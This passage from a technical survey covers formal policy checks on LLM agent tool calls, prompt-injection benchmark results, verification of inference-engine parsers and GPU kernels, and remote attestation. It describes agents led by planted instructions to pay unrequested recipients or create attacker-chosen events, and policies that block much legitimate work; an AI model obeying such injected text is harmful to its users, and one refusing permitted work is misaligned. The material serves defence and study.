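The main example is an agent that may send Alice the public fields of a private report once. The application declares that the message body must come from a tool called `Sanitize`, which selects the public fields, and that Alice's address must come from a specific directory lookup. When the agent tries to send the message, Lean checks the body's label and origin, the actual recipient, and the remaining quota in both the user's and the application's permission lists. It deducts the send from both quotas before the mail tool runs. If the tool fails, neither quota is restored, because the message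 may have gone out anyway.

Widening a limited permission can block a legitimate sequence of actions and allow an unintended one. Suppose an agent may delete B once and A once, and Agenra searches these permissions in that order. The agent can delete A and then B. Now suppose a developer widens the permission for B to cover either A or B. Agenra finds the widened permission first, so deleting A uses it up. The agent can then delete A again, but not B.

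Shivakumar and colleagues use Lean to detect policy revisions that break existing sequences of calls. A revision passes if every sequence the old policy allowed is still possible, with the same tool results. Lean can certify this for sequences of any length, and a check takes about a tenth of a second. Of 51 revisions the researchers wrote themselves, the checks certified all 21 that preserved the required sequences and none of the 30 that didn't. They also certified a change from a real application, Dyad, which had raised its free-message quota from five to ten. Agenra's version of Dyad is only approximate, because Dyad refunds a message that fails and Agenra doesn't.

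Lean also proves that admitted calls stay within their quotas, that checked arguments come from the declared tools, and that each one-time approval permits at most one call. These results assume that the runtime handles one call at a time. They rely on Python code to translate the policy, pass calls to Lean and run exactly the call that Lean approved. The tools must have only their declared effects, the directory must give the right address, and `Sanitize` must remove the private fields. Agenra doesn't isolate the agent from its own Python process, so the guarantee doesn't cover an agent that can run arbitrary Python there.

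### NOMOS: rules compiled from a written policy

PocketFlow, Tether and Agenra need somebody to write a formal policy. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) instead compiles an ordinary document, such as an airline's customer service rules, into checks on tool calls. It uses a language model only to extract candidate rules. Each rule names some tools, a condition from a fixed list, and the sentence it came from. When the agent runs, ordinary code evaluates the conditions using tool results and the user's own messages. The code ignores the model's output, so a rule that requires the user's agreement can't be satisfied by model-generated text saying that the user has agreed.

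NOMOS's compiler checks whether each rule can work, but NOMOS uses no prover. For example, a retailer's instructions said to authenticate customers first, and the extraction step turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until authentication. The blocked tools included the two that perform authentication, so no conversation could have progressed. The compiler removed those two tools from the rule. It also rejects a rule that refers to an argument its tool doesn't have, or that no available tool could satisfy.

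These simple checks found faults in 37% of the candidate rules for an airline and 13% of those for a retailer. In a separate test without the checks or the majority vote over repeated extractions, 8 of the compiler's 14 airline rules and 3 of its 5 retail rules could not function. A rule that passes the checks can operate, but it may not express the sentence it came from. Two rules that pass separately can also block each other. The trusted base therefore includes the extraction step, the code that evaluates each condition and the code that intercepts the calls.

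### Attacks blocked and work lost

The tests differ too much to rank these systems, but they show how much useful work a policy can prevent. The table's NOMOS results come from AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants malicious instructions in the material an agent reads. Hermes here is a language model, not the agent runtime of that name.

| System and test | Successful attacks | Legitimate work without attacks |
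|---|---|---|
| Tether, recorded runs of coding and administration agents | 0 of 344 | Blocked 74 of 1,590 harmless runs (4.7%) |
| Agenra, sending a report with the model Qwen | 15 of 20 without a guard, 0 of 20 with Agenra | 5 of 5 tasks completed either way |
| Agenra, sending a report with the model Hermes | 1 of 20 without a guard, 0 of 20 with Agenra | 5 of 5 tasks completed either way |
| NOMOS, banking | 46.5% without it, 0% with it | Completion fell from 79.2% to 70.8% |
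| NOMOS, Slack | 70.5% without it, 0% with it | Completion fell from 90.5% to 14.3% |
| NOMOS, travel | 10.0% without it, 3.6% with it | Completion fell from 75.0% to 70.0% |
| NOMOS, workspace | 7.3% without it, 0% with it | Completion fell from 87.5% to 65.0% |

Tether's perfect score covers only runs whose actions it can trace and model. It excludes runs with background processes or database queries, which Tether can block but not follow. Among the remaining runs that the researchers could replay, 28.2% in one benchmark and 22.1% in the other required a judgement about content that no data-flow policy can make, such as whether a change to a permitted source file was malicious.

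Tether's false alarm rate is probably optimistic too. Sistla and colleagues refined the policy by testing drafts on benchmark recordings until it stopped blocking too much harmless work, so unfamiliar work would probably set off more alarms. Of the 74 false alarms, 50 came from unrequested edits to protected files. Another 17 came from reading sensitive files, for example when a search of the whole disk opened files the agent didn't need. The runs were recordings, so the test can't measure how many tasks a live agent would have completed by trying another approach.

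Agenra's trials were small. A guard that the researchers wrote by hand for the same task also stopped every unauthorised send, so the trials don't show that the Lean core blocks more attacks than careful ordinary code. Attacks reduced completed deliveries to 5 of 20 for Qwen and 10 of 20 for Hermes, both with Agenra and with no guard. Agenra blocked the harmful messages but didn't get the agents back to their task.

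NOMOS lost most on Slack, where its rules block actions on any channel, user or web address that the user didn't name. Yu and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to how often legitimate tasks require the agent to act on something it found by reading. If a user says "invite the person mentioned in the notes", a rule that checks who named the person can't distinguish this harmless request from an attack. AgentDojo has no written policies, so Yu and colleagues wrote their own and revised the banking one after it obstructed harmless tasks.

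Enforcing a policy can also help an agent succeed. In simulated airline customer service, NOMOS reduced the share of state-changing calls that broke a separate, hand-written set of rules from 66.3% to 2.6%. The share of tasks the agent completed in all three attempts rose from 23% to 37%. A forbidden booking change usually made the task fail, so blocking it gave the agent a chance to try something else. In retail, violations fell from 30.8% to 6.9%, with no clear change in task success.

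Running time is a minor concern for two of the systems. NOMOS takes about 3 microseconds per decision. With Agenra's Lean core, workflows of three to five calls took 1.3 to 3.0 milliseconds, including the tools' own running time. That is up to twice as long as with a Python version of the same checks. Registering a task takes another 22 milliseconds. Tether's tracer is slower. Sistla and colleagues report that it slowed their experiments and suggest faster replacements, but they don't measure the delay.

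### When the proved policy is not the intended one

A proof can be correct even if the policy it covers has gaps. Agenra's original report policy required the message body to be public but didn't restrict its source, so an agent could send Alice unrelated public text. In the trials with Qwen and Hermes, the policy would have allowed five such calls. Shivakumar and colleagues then added a rule that the body must come from `Sanitize`, and this rule rejects all five. An agent could still run `Sanitize` on an attacker's text and send the result, so preventing that requires another rule restricting the input to `Sanitize`.

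The certificate for policy revisions has a similar limit. If a developer raises the send quota from one to two, every old sequence of calls still works, so Lean certifies the change. But the agent can now send the report twice, which the original task forbade. The certificate correctly shows that old workflows are preserved, but a hurried developer could easily mistake it for approval of the new policy.

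NOMOS produced a rule that was too broad. The airline's policy doesn't allow changes to basic economy flights, but it does allow passengers to upgrade the cabin on the same flights. The compiled rule blocked the whole tool for updating flights, including permitted upgrades. Yu and colleagues compared the compiled rules with their hand-written set, which agreed with all 228 airline refusals because it contained the same mistake. They found the error only by checking individual refusals against the policy and the transcripts. Agreement between two formal versions of a policy is weak evidence that either is correct when both may contain the same misreading.

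Another NOMOS rule was too weak. The written travel policy allowed a calendar event only if the user had requested its title and participants. The compiled rule checked only whether the user had asked for some change. In one attack, the user had asked the agent to send an email, so the rule let the agent create an event that an attacker wanted. A separate extraction from the same document produced a rule that would have blocked the event, so the protection depended partly on chance.

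The banking policy also had a gap, because it allowed payments to anyone in the account's transaction history. In 8 of 288 attacked runs, the agent responded to the injected instructions by paying someone in that history. The table doesn't count these payments as successful attacks because the attacker didn't receive the money, but the user hadn't asked for them.

Tether's invariants can help catch such mistakes. They are seven short statements about what must never happen, which are easier to judge than 24 interacting rules, and Lean confirms that the rules satisfy them. This can expose an error in a rule, but not a requirement missing from both the rules and the invariants.

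A policy that refuses everything is trivially secure, so it also helps to check that a policy permits useful work. Agenra's analyser searches for forbidden sequences of calls and for at least one useful sequence. If it finds neither, it reports the policy as vacuous instead of safe.

NOMOS can replay its rules over old conversations to see what they would have blocked. In a telecom example, the written policy required agents to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment. The compiler got this backwards and produced a rule against requesting payment when a bill was overdue. The rule passed every structural check, but the replay showed that it would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests in conversations that had ended successfully. Replay is good at exposing rules that are too strict, but finding one that is too weak takes an attempted violation or someone who compares the rule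 with the original sentence.

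## What can be proved about an inference engine?

No widely used inference engine appears to have a machine-checked proof of its security. There also seems to be no published proof for a GGUF or safetensors parser, an engine's scheduler, or the separation of customers' cached text. The closest results concern similar code outside inference engines, and they suggest that some parts of an engine could feasibly be verified.

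A property is easiest to prove when it can be stated in one sentence and the part it covers is small, runs in one thread and keeps no state between runs. By these criteria, the engine's parts rank roughly as follows, from easiest to hardest.

| Part | What a proof could establish | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Model-file parser | Every file produces a model or an error, and the parser never touches memory outside its buffers | Arithmetic on sizes that an attacker chooses |
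| Memory and cache manager | No request uses a block that holds another customer's text, unless the two may share it | Many operations change the same records |
| Scheduler | The engine never assigns more memory than it has, and every request eventually runs | Progress depends on the operating system and the GPU |
| GPU kernels | Threads stay within their buffers and do not conflict, and the result matches a reference formula | Parallel threads, rounding, and functions with no exact model |
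| Network interface | No protected operation runs without a valid key | Large web libraries and many endpoints |
| Third-party decoders | The same as for the model-file parser | Large, heavily optimised code that the engine's developers do not control |

### A tensor whose size wraps to zero

Suppose a model file declares a tensor (a block of weights) with 2³² rows of 2³⁰ numbers, each taking four bytes. To decide how much memory to request, the loader multiplies these figures:

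2³² × 2³⁰ × 4 = 2⁶⁴.

An unsigned 64-bit integer can hold at most 2⁶⁴ − 1, so the result wraps to zero. The loader then requests a zero-byte buffer, and many memory allocators return a valid-looking address. When the loader copies in the first weight, it writes past the end of the buffer. The file can be tiny because the header only has to declare the dimensions.

For r rows and c columns, the precondition that excludes this is

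4rc ≤ 2⁶⁴ − 1,

where the multiplication is that of ordinary whole numbers, which never wrap. The loader can't test this by multiplying, because its own multiplication wraps. It can divide instead, and reject the file unless c is zero or r is at most (2⁶² − 1)/c, rounded down. For c = 2³⁰ the limit is 2³² − 1, so the example exceeds it by a single row.

A prover turns the safety of the copying loop into a formula. Weight number k, counting from zero, occupies bytes 4k to 4k + 3 of the buffer. The loop is safe if the following holds for all r, c and k:

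if 4rc ≤ 2⁶⁴ − 1, size = 4rc mod 2⁶⁴, and 0 ≤ k < rc, then 4k + 4 ≤ size.

The precondition ensures that "mod 2⁶⁴" changes nothing, so the size is 4rc. Since k is at most rc − 1, 4k + 4 is at most 4rc, which completes the proof. An automated verifier such as Dafny passes the formula to a solver, which searches for values that satisfy the first three conditions and break the last. Here, no such values exist. If a programmer deletes the check, the solver can return r = 2³², c = 2³⁰ and k = 0, for which the last condition becomes 4 ≤ 0, which is false.

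Solvers often struggle when a formula multiplies unknowns together. Langley (2026), in *We have proof automation now*, says it is easy to write something that keeps a solver running for hours with no sign of whether it will finish. When a solver gets stuck like this, a person or a language model can supply the short argument directly.

The prover must also use the machine's arithmetic. If it treats the size as an ordinary whole number, it calculates 2⁶⁴ instead of zero, so the buffer appears large enough and the faulty loader passes. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had AI agents rewrite functions from CPython, the standard Python interpreter, in Lean. The Lean versions of C code use addition and subtraction that wrap at 2⁶⁴.

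An attacker chooses r and c, so the loader has to guarantee the precondition. The prover must show that the check comes before every allocation that uses these numbers. Covering every allocation is the main advantage over patching one flaw at a time. When llama.cpp's developers fixed one overflow and missed another in the same file, no check failed. With a prover, the second allocation would have had its own formula, which would have remained unproved.

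The precondition doesn't make the loader fully robust. A tensor with 2³² − 1 rows of 2³⁰ numbers passes the check and needs about 18 billion gigabytes. A simple further rule is that a tensor can't be larger than the unread part of the file.

### Turning fuzz tests into proofs

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) is the best evidence that such proofs are feasible for existing parsers. On 22 October, Anthropic and the formal-methods company Theorem announced that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, all of them in OSS-Fuzz, Google's programme for continuously fuzzing open-source software.

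A fuzz test is a short program that passes bytes to some function of a library. The project covered 239 of these entry points, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). Anthropic and Theorem restated the outcome that each test expects as a property of the compiled program:

for every input under 64 MB, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion.

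There are more than 2 to the power of 500 million inputs under 64 MB, and the proof covers them all.

Claude wrote the proofs, and the kernel of the proof assistant Rocq, the core program that checks every step, accepted them. The work took a few weeks, whereas verifying the seL4 operating system kernel took 20 person-years. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports about 180 million lines of proof in total, and roughly 600,000 for a binary of 18,000 instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction.

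A reviewer has to read the statement for each entry point and the descriptions of the processor and of Linux that it relies on, but not the 180 million lines of proof. Langley explains that once the statement is right, it matters only that a proof exists, not what it contains, with two exceptions. People may need to repair a proof after the code changes, which is easier if it has a sensible structure, and a very complicated proof can exhaust the checker's memory.

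Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, according to OpenNET. They include logic errors and buffer overflows, such as CVE-2026-56132 in libexpat, an XML parsing library. Some of the proofs are therefore about repaired code and guarantee nothing for users who still have the old version. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic is publishing the proofs for targets that needed no changes, the specifications it could not prove, and trusted components that were previously unpublished. The list omits the proofs about repaired code, perhaps because they would point attackers to bugs that users have not yet patched.

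"Exits normally" is a weak property, since a decompression program that discarded its input and returned nothing would satisfy it. Claude proved a stronger property of the zlib code in the Linux kernel, that it conforms to RFC 1950, the published standard for the zlib format. An engine's parser would likewise need a further specification, for example that each tensor in memory contains exactly the bytes the file assigns to it.

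### What the same method would cover in an engine

EconoTimes and OpenNET name no inference engine or model-file parser among the 123 libraries, and they reveal only a slight overlap with LLM runtimes. Python's standard library uses the XML parser libexpat, so most vLLM servers have it, but loading a model doesn't normally involve XML.

The method would suit a GGUF parser well, since the parser takes bytes and either succeeds or fails. Model files often run to many gigabytes, but a proof limited to 64 MB would still be useful, because most of a file is weights and a header of a few bytes is enough to trigger an overflow like the one above. The proof would rule out all such small malicious files, but not a flaw that appears only when a file actually contains more than 64 MB.

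The other limits matter more. The proofs assume a single-threaded program with all its libraries built in, a fixed amount of memory and hardware that works correctly. Such a proof could not have revealed llama.cpp's sleeping-server flaws, which need two threads to occur. Python-based engines also fall outside these assumptions because they load many libraries while running. A proof about one entry point covers only the library code reachable from it.

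The proofs are also about code for RISC-V processors, while inference servers mostly use x86 or ARM. Compiling the same source for a different processor gives different instructions, and libraries often include hand-written routines for particular processors. A RISC-V proof is strong evidence that the shared source code is sound, but it is not a proof about the program on the server.

Two other projects have begun to close this gap. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, presents a machine-checked proof about a complete 64-bit x86 Linux program, including the standard C library, the first such proof its developers know of. Leip notes that x86 instructions are harder to model than RISC-V ones. However, proving properties of machine code removes the compiler from the trusted base and works for any source language, including hand-written assembly.

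In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) proved properties of the unmodified ARM machine code of libsignal, which implements the Signal messaging protocol. Their agents generated about 6.5 million lines of Lean proof, which depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description. A small team could review those 26,000 lines, though it would be a serious job.

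### The Python layer

These methods could apply quite directly to llama.cpp, which is a compiled C++ program. Much of vLLM, including its scheduler, is in Python, so the machine code that runs is mostly that of the interpreter, CPython. A proof about the scheduler must either cover CPython or assume that it works correctly.

Andrews and Zhang show how large that assumption is. Python has a reference manual but no precise written definition, so in practice the language is whatever CPython does. Their agents copy each function line by line, test the copy against real Python on tens of thousands of inputs, and then prove theorems about it. A second agent must approve the result. By 9 November 2026, 4,071 functions had passed, covering 16% of CPython and 10% of its interpreter core. The work produced 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for bugs that let ordinary Python code crash the interpreter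 or corrupt memory. vLLM may never trigger any of these bugs, but a proof that assumes a correct interpreter wouldn't establish that.

Anthropic and Theorem instead generated a new Rust interpreter for a subset of Python and proved that it matches a formal description of CPython's behaviour. Because the description could be wrong, they also ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both the new interpreter and CPython. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and OpenNET reports that the rest were known edge cases. An engine running on the new interpreter could use only that subset of Python, which seems unrealistic for vLLM as it stands.

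Translating code into a prover's language also finds bugs, even when nobody completes a proof about the whole program. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes how Boris Cherny of Anthropic asked Claude Opus 5.5 to formalise the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents. A few short prompts led to 16 sets of fixes. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, welcome the result but argue that such a run does not yet show whether the code is correct. They say that as proofs become easier to produce, the harder work is choosing the specification, the model and the assumptions.

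### Counting the users of a cache block

For the cache manager, much of the specification is bookkeeping. Because several requests can share a block of the KV cache, the engine keeps a count of each block's users. Let count(b) be the number recorded for block b, and users(b) the number of requests that actually have b in their list of blocks. The central invariant is

count(b) = users(b), and the engine reassigns b only when count(b) = 0.

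The proof is by induction over the operations that can change these values.

| Operation | Change in count(b) | Change in users(b) |
|---|---|---|
| Give a free block to a request | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Let another request share the block | Up by 1 | Up by 1 |
| Finish a request that uses the block | Down by 1 | Down by 1 |

Each operation changes both values equally, so values that match before an operation still match after it. An operation that made a block available while a request was still using it would break the invariant, and the prover would reject it. A proof would therefore rule out, for every workload, the kind of faulty release that KVGuard detects only when a workload triggers it.

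The invariant doesn't determine which requests may share a block, so a second property is needed: two requests share a block only if their text up to that point and their salt are identical. vLLM compares hashes instead of the text itself, so the proof would have to assume that an attacker can't find two different inputs with the same hash, which is reasonable for a strong cryptographic hash but false for a weak one. Neither property rules out the leak through response times.

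A scheduler proof would divide similarly. Showing that the scheduler never assigns more blocks than exist is fairly easy, because this follows from the same records. Showing that every request eventually receives a token requires assuming that the scheduling loop keeps running. The starvation attack that GRIEF found in vLLM broke that assumption, so users could have waited just as long even if the scheduler had a correct proof of this second property.

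### When (10⁸ + 1) − 10⁸ equals 0

Rounding in GPU kernels causes a problem similar to wrapping. In ordinary arithmetic, (10⁸ + 1) − 10⁸ is 1, but in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic it is 0. A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 binary digits of precision, so the representable values near 10⁸ are 8 apart, and 10⁸ + 1 rounds to 10⁸ before the subtraction.

The order of a calculation therefore affects its result. A kernel that starts with 10⁸ and adds 1 eight times returns 10⁸, because each 1 is lost to rounding. A kernel that adds the eight ones together first returns 10⁸ + 8. A proof over the real numbers would show that the two kernels are equivalent, although they return different numbers.

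Some differences are much larger. The sigmoid function, which neural networks use to squeeze a number into the range from 0 to 1, has two standard formulas:

eˣ/(1 + eˣ) and 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

The two formulas are equal for every real x. But at x = 100, eˣ exceeds the largest 32-bit floating-point number and becomes infinity. The first formula then divides infinity by infinity and returns NaN ("not a number"), while the second returns 1. A programmer who relied on a proof about real numbers could therefore replace the working formula with the broken one.

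A proof about floating-point numbers avoids these mistakes, but it can be too strict. Fast kernels often divide a long sum among many threads, which changes the order of the additions and usually alters the last few digits. Requiring exact equality would rule out such a kernel even if it were just as accurate. A looser specification could require the result to stay within a stated distance of the exact value. That would exclude the NaN and allow harmless rounding, but someone would have to choose the distance and prove the bound for each kernel. Rounding also matters when checking a service by repeating its outputs.

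### Thirty GPU kernels

Browne, Lee and Salvi (2026) chose the strict version in *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe*. They gave a language model 30 computations written in PyTorch and asked it to rewrite each as a kernel in CUDA, NVIDIA's GPU programming language. Passing tests is weak evidence that such kernels are correct. Browne and colleagues cite an earlier study in which generated kernels passed a benchmark's tests but failed on a wider range of inputs.

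Each kernel had to pass two checks. Velvet, a program verifier built into Lean, had to show that the kernel gives the same 32-bit result as the PyTorch version for every permitted input. VerCors, a verifier for parallel programs, had to show that the threads stay within their buffers and never conflict over the same memory. If the solver behind Velvet failed, a second language-model agent had 300 seconds per round to finish the proof or explain why the kernel was wrong. Each model had up to five valid attempts at each problem.

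| Kind of computation | Problems | Claude Opus 5: same result / safe / both | GPT-5.6 Terra: same result / safe / both |
|---|---|---|---|
| One input to one output, such as sigmoid | 11 | 11 / 11 / 11 | 6 / 11 / 6 |
| Matrix multiplication | 8 | 8 / 5 / 5 | 8 / 6 / 4 |
| Matrix multiplication with further steps | 7 | 7 / 3 / 3 | 1 / 4 / 0 |
| Calculations over a whole row or tensor, such as softmax | 4 | 4 / 4 / 3 | 3 / 2 / 1 |
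| Total | 30 | 30 / 23 / 22 | 18 / 23 / 11 |

The "both" column is the one that matters, because an equivalence proof establishes little about the CUDA code without the safety proof. Velvet works on a translated version of the kernel in which the threads take turns, and the translation is valid only if the real threads never conflict. One of Opus 5's row calculations passed each check, but never both in the same attempt. The breakdown by type contradicts the paper's statement that the two models passed the safety check on the same 23 problems.

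A correct kernel can fail a check. Opus 5's first attempt at one matrix multiplication already kept every access within bounds, but VerCors couldn't confirm this until the model added annotations stating the buffer sizes, without changing the computation.

The prover also rejected two versions of ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, although only the first behaved differently from PyTorch's. Opus 5 wrote that one as "return 0 if y < 0, otherwise return y", which is correct for real numbers. But floating-point arithmetic also has a negative zero, which is not less than zero, so the kernel returned it unchanged where PyTorch returned ordinary zero. A later version used "y ≤ 0" and agreed with PyTorch on every input, but the prover couldn't establish this. Opus 5 then found a third form that passed.

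The proofs treat the exponential as an unknown function because CUDA's version has no exact model in Lean. If the kernel and the PyTorch version both apply it to the same number, the results match whatever the function is. This avoids false assumptions about the hardware, but it also leaves out true facts about the exponential. GPT-5.6 Terra's softmax kernel found the largest number in a row with a function that ignores NaN, whereas the reference function returns NaN. Velvet rejected all five attempts. For an ordinary exponential, though, a NaN anywhere in the row would make the sum and every output NaN, whichever maximum the kernel used. The prover couldn't use that fact because it treated the exponential as unknown.

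Browne and colleagues list several further assumptions:

- The translators from PyTorch and CUDA into Lean are correct, and so is the solver. The CUDA translator is ordinary code, so others can inspect it, but it accepts only a limited part of CUDA.
- The exponential and similar functions give identical results in the PyTorch version and in the kernel. This can fail if one runs on a CPU and the other on a GPU.
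- Each kernel's preconditions hold when the engine calls it. The model that wrote the kernel chose some of these. Its instructions were to assume as little as possible, but nothing forced it to.

The experiment shows that a language model can produce simple kernels with proofs in less than a day and without a GPU. The whole process took about 9 hours for Opus 5 and 14 hours for GPT-5.6 Terra. The experiment is weaker evidence about the kernels in a production engine, because Browne and colleagues were not trying to write fast kernels and ran each model only once.

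None of the 30 is an attention kernel, the kind that reads the KV cache. That omission matters most for security, because an attention kernel that follows a wrong block number could mix one customer's text into another's answer. A VerCors specification defines which memory each thread may read or write, so in principle it could limit a thread to the blocks listed for its own request. The proof would then have the precondition that the list is correct, which the cache manager's invariant would have to establish. If developers prove the kernel and the cache manager separately, someone still has to check that the kernel's proof assumes exactly what the cache manager's proof establishes. In vLLM, that check would also need to cover the Python code that passes the list from the cache manager to the kernel.

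### Requests, images and video

Some parts of the network interface are much harder to verify than others. Proofs about cryptographic protocols are already feasible. Chaudhuri and colleagues proved, among other things, that stealing a key today does not expose earlier Signal messages. An engine's own rule, complete mediation, is simpler. It requires that no protected operation run unless the request carries a valid key. But vLLM's key covers only some endpoints, so developers would have to decide which operations to protect before they could prove that the rule holds.

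Image and video decoders, such as the FFmpeg one that exposed vLLM servers, are hard to verify because media libraries contain far more code than a GGUF parser and, for speed, often use several threads and hand-written assembly. Proofs about machine code can handle the assembly, but the 123-library project excluded threads.

For now, it is probably more practical to run the decoder in a separate process that can only receive a file and return pixels. The security claim then depends on the operating system's isolation and on the code that receives the pixels. That code is short, but it has to check that the width and height the decoder reports match the number of bytes it sent, using a multiplication that doesn't wrap.

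## How can a user tell that the running service is the code that was audited?

Suppose vLLM's developers proved that no model file could corrupt the server's memory. A customer who sends prompts to a company's vLLM server would still not know whether the company runs the verified release, an older one or a version it has changed. To rely on the proof, the customer would need evidence for every step from the audited source code to the answer the server returns.

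| Step | What can go wrong | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Source to binary | A compromised build machine adds code that is not in the source | A reproducible build |
| Binary to release | Someone replaces the download with another file | The developers' signature |
| Release to running program | The operator runs an old or altered version | Remote attestation |
| Program to weights | The operator loads a smaller, compressed or retrained model | A hash of the weights in the attestation report |
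| Weights to answer | The operator sends some requests to a cheaper model, or a bug corrupts the output | A check on the answer itself |

### Building the same binary twice

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes a way to run a model so that the company hosting it can see neither the prompts nor the weights. Auditors must be able to inspect the source code of the program that handles the prompts and weights, but that is not enough, because whoever compiles the program can add code the auditors never saw.

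With a reproducible build, one party compiles the program and publishes the binary. Others compile the same source and check that the result is identical to the published binary. Ordinary builds often fail this comparison for harmless reasons, such as a compiler recording the time of the build or the build downloading whichever version of a library is newest that day. In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design, the developers also pack the program into a container and turn the container into an image for the protected machine, so those two stages must be reproducible as well. For vLLM, the image would include Python, PyTorch and the GPU kernels.

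If every builder uses the same tampered compiler, they will all produce the same tampered binary. The design paper cites a 2016 talk showing that one set of tools for building protected programs was downloaded over an unencrypted connection, so an attacker on the network could have replaced them.

To sign a release, a developer computes the file's hash and signs it with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the file hasn't changed since. The signature doesn't show that the file was built from the public source code, and an old release with a known flaw still has a valid signature. A customer therefore needs the reproducible build, the signature and a list of versions that are still acceptable.

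### Remote attestation, step by step

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a protected part of a computer. The hardware keeps other software from reading its memory, including the hypervisor, which runs the machine's virtual machines. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine in this way, which makes it a confidential virtual machine. A customer's prompt could reach one as follows:

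1. **Measurement.** When the virtual machine starts, the hardware and its firmware compute a hash of the software image. Changing one byte of the image changes the hash.
2. **Signed report.** The program inside creates a new pair of keys and requests a report. The report contains the measurement and the new public key, and the processor signs it with a key that traces back to the manufacturer.
3. **Comparison.** The customer's software checks the signature and compares the measurement with a value that the developers or an auditor published. If the build is reproducible, anyone can recompute that value from the source.
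4. **Key release.** If the values match, the customer encrypts the prompt with the public key from the report. Only the program inside the enclave has the private key, so the operator passes on a message it can't read.

The model's owner can protect the weights similarly, by having a key server check the report before it sends the enclave the key that decrypts them. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* describes encrypting the container image that holds the model, which makes the image useless until it reaches a verified enclave. But if the key server belongs to the owner's cloud account, an attacker who takes over an administrator's login can edit the server's policy and obtain the weights without compromising the enclave.

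The customer must also be connected to the machine that produced the report. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on attested TLS, which combines attestation with an ordinary encrypted connection. An attacker can let a client verify a genuine server while diverting the client's data to a compromised one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented the attack. The affected systems include the one Meta uses for private AI processing in WhatsApp.

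Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes this design as technology the company was researching and building, so the paper is not evidence that Claude's servers work this way.

### Which model is inside?

The program in Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design is a general loader that can run many models. Its measurement identifies the loader but not the weights. The loader can close this gap by hashing the weights before it uses them and adding the result to a hash chain. If v₀ is the measurement at start-up and H is the hash function, the chain could be

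v₁ = H(v₀, H(weights)), v₂ = H(v₁, H(configuration)).

A customer who knows the expected files can recompute v₂. The chain should include the configuration because a setting such as `--trust-remote-code` can undo a guarantee that the audited code provides.

*VeriSMo* (Zhou, Anjali and colleagues, 2024) presents a verified program that maintains such a chain inside an AMD confidential virtual machine. VeriSMo runs with more privileges than the guest operating system, which would run the inference engine. When the guest requests a report, the processor signs a statement of VeriSMo's identity, and VeriSMo signs the chain.

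Zhou and colleagues wrote VeriSMo in Rust and verified it with Verus, a proof tool for that language. Because a hostile hypervisor can interrupt VeriSMo at any moment and change the state of the hardware, they divided the proof into two layers. The upper layer describes the hardware and everything the hypervisor can do, and shows that the virtual machine's memory stays private and intact if VeriSMo meets certain conditions whenever it uses the hardware. The lower layer shows that the Rust code always meets those conditions. The specifications and proofs for the code are about twice as long as the code. Verus checks both layers in about six minutes on a 32-core machine, and VeriSMo barely slows the virtual machine.

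The proof attempt exposed a flaw that AMD's own security module shared:

1. The guest asks the module to share one of its memory pages with the hypervisor.
2. The hypervisor connects that page's address to the physical memory where the module keeps a secret key.
3. The guest asks the module to make the page private again. The module grants it access, and the guest can read the key.

Erasing the page before granting access fixes the flaw. Each request passes the module's checks, so a test would need a hypervisor that changes the mapping after one request and before the next. AMD fixed its module after Zhou and colleagues reported the flaw in May 2023.

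VeriSMo's proof doesn't cover the inference engine. A confidential virtual machine running vLLM 0.14.0 with a video model could produce a valid attestation report even though a malicious video could let an attacker take over the server through the decoder flaw. The attacker would then be inside the enclave, where the customers' prompts are. Because attestation only identifies the code, the audit has to show whether it is safe.

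### Extending the enclave to the GPU

Most of an engine's work happens on the GPU, so a CPU enclave alone leaves the prompts exposed. NVIDIA's recent data-centre GPUs have a confidential mode that encrypts traffic to and from the CPU and produces a second signed report. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026), a remote user verifies both reports, and the GPU releases its session keys only after the attestation chain passes verification.

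Servers with several GPUs have a further gap. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) examines NVIDIA's B300 servers, where the host runs the software that controls the switch between the GPUs. A customer can confirm that the GPUs are in confidential mode, but can't yet verify that software's identity or configuration, or the switch's routing tables, so all three remain in the trusted base.

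Published measurements of the throughput loss vary widely. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) measured a loss of 4–8% on the older H100 GPU. Yin and Wang measured 13–27% on newer Blackwell GPUs, while Asad and Grunseid measured 1–3% with a well-tuned system and 30–40% with unsuitable settings.

The cause of the loss explains much of this spread. Matrix multiplication on the B300 runs at 99.8% of its normal speed in confidential mode, but each small copy between the CPU and GPU takes about 330 microseconds to set up, and copies that would normally overlap have to wait for each other. vLLM's default scheduling relies on that overlap, and turning that scheduling off recovered 57% of the loss in one of Yin and Wang's workloads. Both pairs of researchers work for companies in this business, and many of Yin and Wang's figures come from single runs, so an operator should measure its own workload.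 The slowdown does not look like a strong reason to avoid GPU enclaves, though an operator who keeps the default settings may conclude otherwise.

### Attacks on the hardware

An attestation report is only as reliable as the hardware that produces it. *PAL*M* (2026), a scheme for attesting properties of a model, makes the usual assumption that Intel's processor, its TDX software and NVIDIA's GPU all work correctly. Since October 2025, researchers have forged reports on both Intel and AMD processors.

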